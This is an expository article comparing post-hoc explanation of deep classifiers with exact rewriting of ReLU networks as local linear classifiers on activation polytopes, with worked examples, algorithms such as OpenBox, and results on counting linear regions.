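# Piecewise-linear networks that can be read directly, compared with post-hoc explanation of deep classifiers

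## Two ways to explain a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many of the most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the input through several layers of simple numerical units. Anyone who has the file can see the network's arithmetic, but a person who reads its millions of numbers learns little about why one photograph is classified as a husky and another as a wolf. Researchers have responded in two ways. Some use post-hoc explanation, which leaves the trained network as it is and estimates or summarises its behaviour from outside. Others look for models whose own computation a person can read. Piecewise-linear networks do not fit neatly into either group, because anyone who has the weights of such a network can rewrite it exactly, after training, as a list of ordinary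 linear classifiers.

### Linear classifiers, ReLU units and polytopes

The last layer of a classifying network produces one number per class, the logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the network usually applies the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so explaining the logits is enough to explain which class the network predicts.

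The simplest way to compute a score is with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a fixed weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the intercept (w·x + b in vector notation). Suppose a bank scores the risk of default as 0.8 times the number of late payments, minus 0.5 times the years in steady work, minus 1, and predicts default when the score is above zero. An applicant with three late payments and two years of work scores 2.4 − 1 − 1 = 0.4, so the classifier predicts default. The late payments contribute 2.4 to that score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) accept this product of weight and value as a sensible measure of a feature's contribution in a linear system. The sign of a weight gives the direction of the effect and its size gives the strength, provided the features are on comparable scales. Scale matters because counting work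 in months instead of years would divide its weight by twelve without changing any prediction.

The inputs whose score is zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. With two features it is a line, and with three it is a plane. The hyperplane divides the input space into two half-spaces, one containing the predicted defaults and the other containing everyone else. The intersection of finitely many half-spaces is a convex polytope, a flat-sided region that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Some geometers use the word only for bounded regions, but in work on neural networks a polytope may be unbounded.

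A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs max{0, z}, which is its input z when z is positive and zero otherwise. In the first layer of a network, a hyperplane separates the inputs that switch the unit on from those that leave it off. For example, a risk score might include 0.8 times the output of a unit whose input is the number of late payments minus two. The weight on late payments is then zero up to the second late payment and 0.8 after that, so each side of the hyperplane has a different linear classifier.

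More hidden units make more cuts in the input space. The list of which units are on and which are off for a given input is its activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern fill a convex polytope, called the activation polytope. Inside it, the network applies a single set of weights and intercepts, called the local linear classifier. In a two-input example from *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020), the two units of the first layer cut a square along its diagonals into four regions, and four more units in a second layer bring the count to 22. Every feedforward ReLU network computes a continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, as *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) sets out. A class's decision region, the set of inputs assigned to that class, is a union of polytopes and need not be convex.

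### Approximating, rewriting and designing

This comparison uses LIME, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad throughout as its examples of post-hoc approximation. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small linear model to a classifier's outputs on perturbed versions of one input. Grad-CAM, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), uses the gradients of a class score at a late convolutional layer to draw a coarse heat map of the image areas that raise that score. SmoothGrad averages the gradient of a class score over many noisy copies of the input. All three explain a trained network without changing it. They produce post-hoc attributions, which are scores for each feature or image area. LIME's scores come from its linear model, which serves as a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original near one input.

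Exact rewriting also begins with a finished network. In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved that a piecewise-linear network is mathematically equivalent to a set of linear classifiers, one per convex polytope, and gave a method for computing them. They required an interpretation to be equivalent to the network and to give similar explanations for similar inputs. They used "interpretable" narrowly, to mean that a model provides the features that define its decision boundary in closed form, and they set no limit on the number of features or boundaries.

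That limit has to come from training or designing the network so that its exact description is short. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, Sudjianto and Zhang (2021) penalise the size of a ReLU network's weights, which leaves fewer segments. On a two-dimensional practice problem with circular classes, they end up with little more than ten non-trivial linear models, few enough for a person to look through.

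The literature often uses "intrinsic" for both rewriting and designing. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) makes the usual distinction, in which intrinsic interpretability concerns the design of a model and post-hoc interpretability concerns the analysis of an existing one. By this definition, rewriting is post-hoc. But Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues equate "post-hoc" with methods that work on any black box, so they describe what they extract from a pre-trained ReLU network as intrinsic interpretability. Similarly, Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics*, list ReLU networks, with their unwrapping tool, among the inherently interpretable models. In the toolbox, however, this label depends as much on access to the weights as on the model.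 If a user trains the same kind of network elsewhere and loads it, the toolbox treats it as a black box, because the loading procedure considers only the prediction function.

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) counts a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. This newer criterion also leaves it unclear whether local linear classifiers count as intrinsic. A local classifier produces the network's output exactly, but nobody can edit its weights for one polytope alone, because the network stores only the shared weights that determine all the local classifiers.

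It seems best to distinguish "exact rewriting" from "intrinsic interpretability". Exact rewriting means listing the pieces of a trained piecewise-linear network, however long the list. A model is intrinsically interpretable if its explanation is part of the computation that produces its output. Listing a network's pieces does not by itself give the network this property.

### What an explanation covers, and whether it is true

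Sudjianto and Zhang define local interpretability as evaluating feature effects at a single point or in a small neighbourhood around it, and global interpretability as evaluating them over the entire dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature that matters near one input may hardly matter overall. In a piecewise-linear network, one local linear classifier is a local explanation, and the full list of polytopes and classifiers is a global one. Sudjianto and Zhang rate sparse ReLU networks at four stars out of four for local interpretability and two and a half for global, the same marks they give a decision tree. They assigned the stars by their own judgement on a checklist, without testing readers, but one would expect such a gap when each piece is simple and there are many pieces.

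Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its prediction, from its plausibility, or how convincing it is to people. They describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model reached that prediction. In such a case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind.

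Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights are unrelated to how the classifier works. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement.

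They also doubt that anyone will achieve strict faithfulness, because an interpretation is an approximation and so loses information, and they recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Exact rewriting is an exception, at least for the function from inputs to outputs. Whether it is also an exception for the "reasoning process" depends on what one means by the phrase. For example, the list of the 22 regions of the toy network above reproduces every output but does not show that all 22 come from the same six hidden units.

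Models built to be readable need the same scrutiny. Jacovi and Goldberg regard inherent interpretability as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention, the weighting of input words inside many language models, which researchers took for a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on it. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) explain that a network can compute its explanation alongside the prediction instead of on the way to it, which makes the explanation a rationalisation even though it is part of the model. They also caution that gradients are intrinsic to the model but are not used to build its prediction, and that reading them as feature importance is ambiguous. This concern applies directly to exact rewriting, because the weights of a local linear classifier are the gradients of the logits inside its polytope.

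### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). She limits her argument mainly to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. She calls a model interpretable if its form is constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the domain, but she says no single definition could serve every field.

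Her first premise is that accuracy does not in general require a black box. She argues that when the data are structured and the features meaningful, complex and simple models often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. Her other main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. A machine-learned list of three rules, using age, sex and prior offences, has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

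The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it looks in a debate about neural networks. Rudin herself notes that human experts designed COMPAS, rather than a standard learning algorithm, and that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. It is a good example of unnecessary secrecy and inputs. The grid project is more relevant to the premise, though it also concerns tabular data.

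Rudin next argues that explanations of a black box cannot be fully faithful. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the user does not know when. Even when the two models' outputs agree, they may reach them in different ways. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the fitted model could have used race even if COMPAS used only those two.

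Rudin adds that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, so the original would already have been interpretable. Exact rewriting casts doubt on that inference. The rewritten network equals the original everywhere, and its coefficients come from the network's own weights, so it cannot substitute one feature for another. But a perfectly faithful rewrite is not necessarily understandable, since a list of a million linear classifiers is no easier to understand than the original network.

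The remaining premises are about use. An explanation may be correct and still leave out too much. Rudin shows that saliency maps, which mark the influential parts of an image, can look nearly the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". A judge who cannot see inside a risk score cannot tell how to combine it with outside facts, and many judges may not know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms contain at least one. Exact rewriting would help with the first two problems, since it gives signed weights for each class and shows which inputs have no weight. It would not reduce typing errors, because the rewritten network still has the same 130 inputs.

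Rudin therefore concludes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She theorises that one often will, because a finite dataset usually admits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and a large and varied set probably includes some simple ones. Even when a simple model exists, finding it can be a hard optimisation problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts that post-hoc methods can succeed, but argues that standard training does nothing to guarantee it, and that this same multiplicity of models, the Rashomon problem, can make even a faithful explanation arbitrary.

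The argument is weaker for images. Rudin concedes that sparsity, her usual measure for tabular data, makes no sense for pixels. She instead proposes networks that compare parts of an image with learned prototypes. So far, these are about as accurate as the networks they are based on.

### Lipton's doubt about linear models

All of this assumes that people can read the simple model once they have it. Lipton (2016) questioned that assumption in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, two years before Rudin wrote. He distinguishes three meanings of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably converges to a unique solution. A linear model does well on algorithmic transparency,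 but it is not simulatable with thousands of features, or decomposable with heavily engineered ones. Lipton therefore denies that linear models are intrinsically interpretable, and suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a large enough linear model. Ribeiro and colleagues, whose method produces linear explanations, agree that hundreds of active weights are too many for any user, so they cap the number.

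Rudin would not dispute much of this, since she asks for sparse models and cites the estimate that people can handle about seven things at once. The objection is stronger against exact rewriting, which guarantees only linearity. Lipton notes that a decision tree can be huge even when the path from root to leaf for any one case is short, so simulatability may mean two different things. The same is true of a piecewise-linear network. Following the model on one input requires reading one local linear classifier, which may be manageable if there are few features, but understanding the whole model requires reading every local classifier.

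Even a short list of weights can mislead someone who takes it for a description of the world. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. In both cases the weight describes exactly how the model uses vaccination.

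## From trained weights to polytopes and linear classifiers

Tao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Piecewise Linear Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, distinguish two ways of writing down a piecewise-linear function. One lists its regions and gives a linear function for each. The other is a network, which computes the same function more compactly without listing the regions. Training produces a network, which can be rewritten exactly as a list using only matrix multiplication and, to tidy the result, linear programming.

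### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one score:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = 2h₁ − 3h₂ + 0.5

The network predicts the positive class if the score exceeds 0. At the point (0.8, 0.6), h₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is 0.2, so the score is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.7 and the prediction is positive.

Both units are on at this point, and as long as they stay on, ReLU passes its input through unchanged. The score is therefore 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 3(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = −x₁ + 5x₂ − 1.5. At (0.8, 0.6) this gives −0.8 + 3 − 1.5 = 0.7, as before. If only h₂ is off, its term disappears and the score is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5. The formulas for the four on/off combinations together describe the whole network.

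| Units on | Inputs with this pattern | Score | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −x₁ + 5x₂ − 1.5 | depends on the input |
| h₁ only | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5 | positive |
| h₂ only | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | −3x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.5 | depends on the input |
| neither | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | 0.5 | positive |

Neighbouring classifiers give the same score where their polytopes meet. On the line x₁ = x₂, for instance, the first two rows both give 4x₁ − 1.5. The weights still change across that line, from (−1, 5) to (2, 2). Subtracting the second vector from the first gives (−3, 3), which is the weight vector of h₂, (1, −1), multiplied by h₂'s coefficient in the score, −3.

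### Multiplying out a deeper network

With more layers the substitution is the same, but it needs matrices. Let Wₖ and bₖ be the weights and biases of layer k. The layer multiplies the previous layer's output by Wₖ, adds bₖ to get a vector zₖ, and applies ReLU to each entry. Now fix an activation pattern, and let Dₖ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit of layer k that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. For any input with this pattern, ReLU(zₖ) = Dₖzₖ, because multiplying by Dₖ keeps the positive entries and sets the others to zero. A network with two hidden layers then has the logits

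W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + (W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃).

The product in front of x contains the weights of the local linear classifier, one row per class. The bracketed term is the intercept, in which each bias passes through all later layers. In the small network, W₁ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output weights are (2, −3). With both units on, D₁ is the identity matrix, so the local weights are (2, −3)W₁ = (−1, 5) and the intercept is 2 × (−1) + 0.5 = −1.5.

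For any number of layers it is easiest to keep a running total. Write zₖ = Mₖx + cₖ, starting from M₁ = W₁ and c₁ = b₁. The next layer then has

Mₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖMₖ and cₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Dₖcₖ + bₖ₊₁,

and the last step, at the output layer, yields the classifier. Robinson, Rasheed and San (2019), in *Dissecting Deep Neural Networks*, shorten the bookkeeping by appending a constant 1 to the input. The biases then become an extra column of each weight matrix, and for a fixed pattern the whole network collapses into a single matrix.

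Sudjianto and colleagues prove in their local linear model theorem that, for every pattern that some input produces, the network equals w·x + b on the corresponding polytope, with w and b given by the products above. In a two-class network they pass this score through the logistic function, so the network is an ordinary logistic regression inside each polytope. Two years earlier, Chu and colleagues had proved a somewhat more general version that allows any activation function made of finitely many straight segments. They record which segment each unit's input falls on. The diagonal entries are then the slopes of those segments, and a segment whose line does not pass through the origin also adds a constant. ReLU has two segments, with slopes 0 and 1, and leaky ReLU replaces the 0 with a small positive slope.

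### Why each piece is convex

The running total also gives the boundaries of the polytope. A hidden unit in layer k is on when its entry of Mₖx + cₖ is above zero and off when that entry is zero or less. Each of the N hidden units therefore contributes one linear inequality in x. (Chu and colleagues count 2N, because a segment in the middle of a general activation function has two ends. For ReLU one end is always at infinity.)

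An input has the chosen pattern if and only if it satisfies all N inequalities. This needs proof because Mₖ and cₖ were computed on the assumption that the earlier layers have that pattern. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) prove it layer by layer in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*. The input to the first layer's units is W₁x + b₁ whatever the pattern, so x satisfies the first layer's inequalities if and only if it puts those units in the chosen states. For such an x, multiplying by D₁ has the same effect as applying ReLU, so M₂x + c₂ is the true input to the second layer's units. The same argument then applies to each later layer in turn.

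The set of inputs that satisfy all N inequalities is convex. Suppose two points p and q both satisfy m·x + c > 0, and take any point tp + (1 − t)q on the segment between them, with t from 0 to 1. At that point, m·x + c equals t(m·p + c) + (1 − t)(m·q + c), a weighted average of two positive numbers, so it is also positive. The same argument works for ≤ 0. The whole segment therefore satisfies all N inequalities whenever p and q do. Each input has exactly one pattern, so the polytopes fill the input space without overlapping.

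N units allow 2ᴺ combinations of on and off, but many of them never occur for any input. Robinson and colleagues tabulate a layer of three units over two inputs. The units' three boundary lines cut the plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one of the eight patterns never occurs. Later layers rule out more combinations. The toy network of Sudjianto and colleagues has a layer of two units followed by a layer of four. When only the first unit of the first layer is on, the four later units switch on one after another as its output passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, so only five of the sixteen conceivable patterns for the second layer occur.

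This dependence on earlier layers also explains why the boundaries of later units bend. Suppose the small network's score were the input to another ReLU unit. That unit would switch where the score is zero. This is the line x₁ − x₂ = 1/6 where only h₂ is on, and the line −x₁ + 5x₂ = 1.5 where both units are on. The two lines meet at (7/12, 5/12), which lies on x₁ + x₂ = 1, where h₁ switches. The boundary bends there but does not break, because the score is continuous. The new unit would split two of the four polytopes, giving six pieces, all convex because the new boundary is straight within each old polytope. Such a boundary is usually called a bent hyperplane. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, point out that, unlike a flat hyperplane, it can cross itself or fall into separate parts.

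### OpenBox

Chu and colleagues turned the derivation into an algorithm called OpenBox. For each training input, it runs the network forward and notes the activation pattern. If that pattern is already stored, it moves on to the next input. Otherwise, it multiplies out the matrices and stores the pattern with its local linear classifier and the inequalities of its polytope.

To find a pattern, the algorithm makes one forward pass as far as the last hidden layer, which takes one multiplication for each weight up to that point. Multiplying out the classifier takes d + 1 multiplications for each entry in every weight matrix after the first, where d is the number of inputs, because the running product has d columns and an intercept. One network in the OpenBox experiments has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, and two outputs. A forward pass takes 784 × 8 + 8 × 2 = 6,288 multiplications,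 and a new classifier takes (8 × 2 + 2 × 2) × 785 = 15,700. Even if each of the 8,000 training images had its own pattern, the total would be about 176 million multiplications, which is little work for a computer.

Chu and colleagues say that the computation grows linearly with the number of training inputs and with d. This is correct for a fixed network, but it treats the layer widths as constants. Two neighbouring layers of a thousand units each multiply the computation for a classifier by a million. If one wants only the classifier for one input, differentiating the logits at that input avoids most of this computation, since the local weights are the gradients. The longer calculation is worthwhile when one also wants the polytope.

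OpenBox lists only the polytopes that contain training data, and adds others when new inputs fall in them. The proof of equivalence, however, concerns the complete set. Suppose that every training input of the small network satisfied x₁ + x₂ > 1. OpenBox would then return only the first two rows of the table, which do not show that the network applies a different rule, −3x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.5, to the point (0.5, 0.2) and puts it in the negative class. Single predictions can still be explained, because one can always compute the classifier for a given input. But a general claim, such as "no polytope gives this feature a positive weight", holds only for the polytopes on the list. The "unwrapper" of Sudjianto and colleagues also works through the training data and has the same limit. They consider it unrealistic to examine every possible pattern, and unnecessary for interpreting a trained network.

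Other algorithms do produce the complete list. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* uses a breadth-first search, starting from the pattern of any input. The search finds which inequalities form the sides of that polytope, then switches the corresponding unit for each side to get the neighbour's pattern. This works because two polytopes that share a side differ in the state of a single unit, a fact that *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) also uses. The search repeats these steps for every new polytope until it finds no more. In the small network, it reaches all four polytopes within two steps of any starting point. Most networks of practical size have far too many polytopes for the search to finish.

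### Removing the inequalities that do no work

A polytope in a network with a thousand hidden units is defined by a thousand inequalities, most of which may have no effect on its shape. An inequality is redundant if the others already imply it. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2020), which rewrites networks to verify the safety of robots, reports that the inequalities for an arbitrary activation pattern often include redundant ones.

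Each of the small network's four polytopes has two sides, and neither is redundant. But inputs with both units on and a negative prediction satisfy three inequalities, x₁ + x₂ > 1, x₁ > x₂ and −x₁ + 5x₂ ≤ 1.5, and one of these is redundant. To test x₁ > x₂, we minimise x₁ − x₂ subject to the other two. This is a linear program, meaning that both the expression and the constraints are linear, and standard software solves it quickly. The minimum is 1/6, at the corner (7/12, 5/12). Because the minimum is positive, the other two inequalities already imply x₁ > x₂, so we can delete x₁ > x₂.

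*Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the general form of the test. The test takes each inequality in turn, minimises its left-hand side subject to all the others, and removes it if the minimum is zero or more. The program also keeps a copy of the tested inequality, loosened by 1, so that the minimum cannot be minus infinity. The order of removal does not affect the result. *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) notes that if a polytope has the full dimension of the input space, only one smallest set of inequalities describes it. Chu and colleagues use an older procedure, Caron's method, for the same purpose. They then read the coefficients of the remaining inequalities as an explanation of why an input belongs to its polytope, separate from the explanation of its score.

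Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all choices of weights, the polytopes of a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs have at most 2d sides on average, however wide or deep the network is. In their experiments, networks with four inputs and 64 hidden units had 7.85 sides per polytope on average, so about 56 of the 64 inequalities were redundant. This helps someone reading a model with a handful of features, but it helps much less with images, where 784 pixels would permit an average of 1,568 sides. The average also includes the many polytopes that contain no data. On all three real datasets that Gaines and Bi tried, the polytopes containing training data tended to have more than 2d sides.

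### Convolution, pooling and smooth units

Most image classifiers contain layers other than plain weight matrices, but many of these layers fit the same scheme. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. This is a linear operation, and Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, write it as multiplication by a large matrix with many zeros and repeated entries. A 3 × 3 filter on a 28 × 28 image, with the edges padded to keep the output the same size, becomes a 784 × 784 matrix with at most nine non-zero entries per row. This matrix takes the place of Wₖ. Average pooling, which replaces each small block of values by its mean, and batch normalisation, which in a finished network only rescales and shifts each value, can be handled in the same way. A residual connection, which carries a layer's input past the layer and adds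 it to the output, adds a further matrix to the product DₖWₖ.

Max-pooling replaces each block of values with the largest one, so the pattern must also record the position of the largest value in every block. The corresponding matrix has a single 1 in each row, at that position. Each other value in the block adds an inequality requiring the selected value to be at least as large, so a 2 × 2 block adds three inequalities. The same method works for a maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums. ReLU is in effect a maxout unit with two candidates, its input and zero. The same proof of convexity applies in each case, because every condition is still a linear inequality once the earlier choices are fixed.

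Because the matrices get large in practice, *SplineCam*, a tool that draws the polytopes on a two-dimensional slice of the input space, stores convolution matrices in a sparse format and looks up rows only when needed. It also replaces max-pooling with average pooling for simplicity, so its pictures of the VGG image classifiers are exact for the modified networks rather than the originals.

A network with smooth activation functions cannot be rewritten exactly as a finite list of linear functions. The slope of the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is not constant on any interval, so a constant factor cannot replace the function there. The gradient at any input still gives a linear function, but it matches the network only at that point, so an exact list would have to be infinite. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a piecewise-linear network can approximate a network with sigmoid units as closely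 as one likes, but an exact rewriting of the approximation is only a surrogate for the original network. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) suggest using "soft" polytopes for GELU and Swish, two smooth relatives of ReLU. This may be a useful way to think about such networks, but it is not exact.

*Mad Max* derives the local linear classifiers from the theory of splines, which are functions built from simple pieces. A max-affine spline is the maximum of several affine functions (linear functions with an intercept). Every ReLU, maxout or max-pooling unit is one, and a network is a composition of them. Balestriero and Baraniuk write the final layer's output as A[x]x + B[x], where A and B are constant within each polytope. For a ReLU network, A[x] is the product of the weight matrices and 0/1 matrices from above, and B[x] is the intercept.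 The result is mathematically the same, but the spline notation makes it easy to see when the whole function is convex. A maximum of affine functions is always convex, and composing layers preserves convexity if no weight after the first layer is negative. The small network doesn't meet this condition because one of its later weights is −3.

### Polytopes, linear regions and decision regions

The literature uses "region" for several different things, and mixing them up can lead to a wrong explanation. One is the activation polytope. Another is the maximal linear region, the largest connected set on which the network applies one affine function, regardless of which units produce it. In the small network the two coincide, because the four scores in the table are all different. If the weight of h₂ in the score changes from −3 to 0, the unit still switches on and off at x₁ = x₂, so there are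 still four patterns, but only two scores remain: 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.5 above the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and the constant 0.5 below it. The four activation polytopes then form two linear regions, so examining each polytope separately would turn up each function twice.

Merging polytopes can also destroy convexity. Stargalla and colleagues give a network with six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) from two inputs x and y. It has seven activation patterns. Two of them occur only on half-lines where y = 0, and exist because a unit whose input is exactly zero counts as off. The other five cover areas of the plane, and on three of these areas the output is −y. Together these three areas form the lower half-plane plus a wedge above it, which is connected but not convex. So the network has seven regions if every activation pattern counts, five if the half-lines are excluded, four if polytopes are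 merged but regions must be convex, and three if merged regions can be non-convex. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in common use, and traced several small errors in published papers to confusion between them. A reported number of "linear regions" is hard to interpret unless the paper states which definition it uses.

The choice also matters for explanation, because activation polytopes depend on how the network computes its function, while maximal linear regions depend only on the function. When h₂ has an output weight of 0, deleting it changes no output but reduces the number of polytopes from four to two. Other weight changes, such as doubling the weights and bias of h₁ and halving its output weight, leave both the function and the polytopes unchanged. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that almost every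 ReLU architecture has some networks whose function determines their weights completely, apart from such rescaling and the order of the units. But they also construct networks whose function leaves some weights undetermined even though no unit can be removed without changing it.

One can find a class's decision region by going through the polytopes one at a time. Within a polytope, the network predicts the class where its logit is larger than each of the others, and each comparison is again a linear inequality. The class therefore occupies a convex, possibly empty, part of each polytope, and its decision region is the union of these parts.

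In the small network, with the weight of −3 restored, the negative class consists of two parts. Where only h₂ is on, it is the set with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1/6. Where both units are on, it is the set with x₁ + x₂ > 1 and −x₁ + 5x₂ ≤ 1.5. With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the negative class lies below a line that rises at 45 degrees up to (7/12, 5/12) and then has a slope of 1/5. Although this class is a union of two polytopes with different classifiers, it is convex. The positive class is not convex, because the points (0, −0.1) and (2, 0.8) have scores of 0.2 and 0.5, but their midpoint, (1, 0.35), has a score of −0.75.

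The positive class also includes inputs from all four polytopes, so inputs with the same prediction can have very different explanations. At (0.8, 0.6) the local weights are −1 and 5, so the second feature has much more influence than the first. At (0.2, 0.4) both units are off, so both weights are zero and the positive prediction comes entirely from the intercept.

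## How many polytopes there are, and what happens in large models

The small network above has four polytopes, which fit in a table. A network with a few hundred hidden units can have more polytopes than any computer could store. The number depends most on how many inputs the network has, but also on its depth and weights. Far fewer polytopes contain data.

### Why depth can multiply the pieces

In a network with one hidden layer of N units, N hyperplanes cut the input space into polytopes. With d inputs, they make at most

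C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

pieces, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the N hyperplanes. Three lines in a plane make at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces. A fourth line crosses the other three, so it passes through four of the seven pieces and splits each in two, which makes 11.

A unit in a second layer can split more pieces than that, because its boundary bends. Gaines and Bi draw an example with three units in the first layer and one in the second. The second-layer unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses one of the three lines, and forms a ring that splits six of the seven pieces in two, so the network has 13 polytopes. That is two more than four units in a single layer could make.

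With more layers this gain can compound. Take one input x between 0 and 1, and a layer of two units that computes

t = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. If a second layer applies the same formula to t, its output rises and falls twice, once as t rises and once as t falls. Each further layer doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten layers of two units each make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces, whereas a single layer of 20 units makes at most 21.

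Montúfar and colleagues generalised this folding to several inputs in 2014. They proved that with d inputs and L hidden layers of n units each, where n is at least d, some choice of weights produces at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) × [C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d)]

linear regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. L is in the exponent, so this number grows exponentially with depth. For two inputs and four layers of 40 units it is 20⁶ × 821, or about 53 billion.

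### Why typical counts are lower

The theorem is about the best choice of weights, and training is unlikely to find it. In the one-input example, every doubling of the pieces also doubles the slopes, which reach ±1,024 after ten layers. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) looked instead at networks with random weights, such as a network has before training. They showed that the expected number of activation polytopes per unit of volume is at most

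(TN)^d / d!

where N is now the total number of hidden units in all layers, and T is a constant that depends on the size of the gradients and the distribution of the biases. Depth does not appear in the formula. The one-layer maximum is also close to N^d / d! when N is much larger than d, so a deep network typically has about as many polytopes as a single layer with the same number of units. In their experiments this remained roughly true during training.

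Depth does not always increase the number of pieces a network can have. The toy network of Sudjianto and colleagues has layers of two and four units. Where both first-layer units are on, the four second-layer units cut along four different lines and make 11 pieces. In each of the two regions where only one is on, the four cuts are parallel and make five pieces. Where neither is on, the second layer's input is constant, so there is one piece. The total is 11 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 22, which is the most this architecture can have and is also possible with a single layer of six units.

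The same researchers trained a network with four layers of 40 units on a noisy wave with one input. By Montúfar's theorem, some network of this shape has at least 40³ × 41 = 2,624,000 pieces. A single layer of 160 units has at most 161. The trained network used 64 on its training data, so in this case the theoretical maximum is a very poor guide to how many pieces a trained network uses.

This is reassuring only for models with few inputs, because d is also an exponent. For 160 units and 35 inputs, about the size of a small credit model, N^d / d! is roughly 10³⁷.

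### Counting the regions of a given network

There is no known fast way to count the regions of a given network. Stargalla and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six of their definitions of a region. It is therefore at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic formula, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do in polynomial time. For any set of hyperplanes through the origin, they constructed a network with exactly one region for each piece into which the hyperplanes divide the space. Counting those pieces was already known to be #P-hard, so counting regions is too.

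With two hidden layers, even deciding whether the network's function has more than one linear region is NP-complete. The proof turns a logic formula into a network whose output is zero everywhere unless the formula has a solution, in which case the output rises to a small peak near the corresponding corner of a cube. Deciding whether this network has more than one region therefore decides whether the formula has a solution. With three or more hidden layers, even estimating the number of regions to within an exponential factor is NP-hard.

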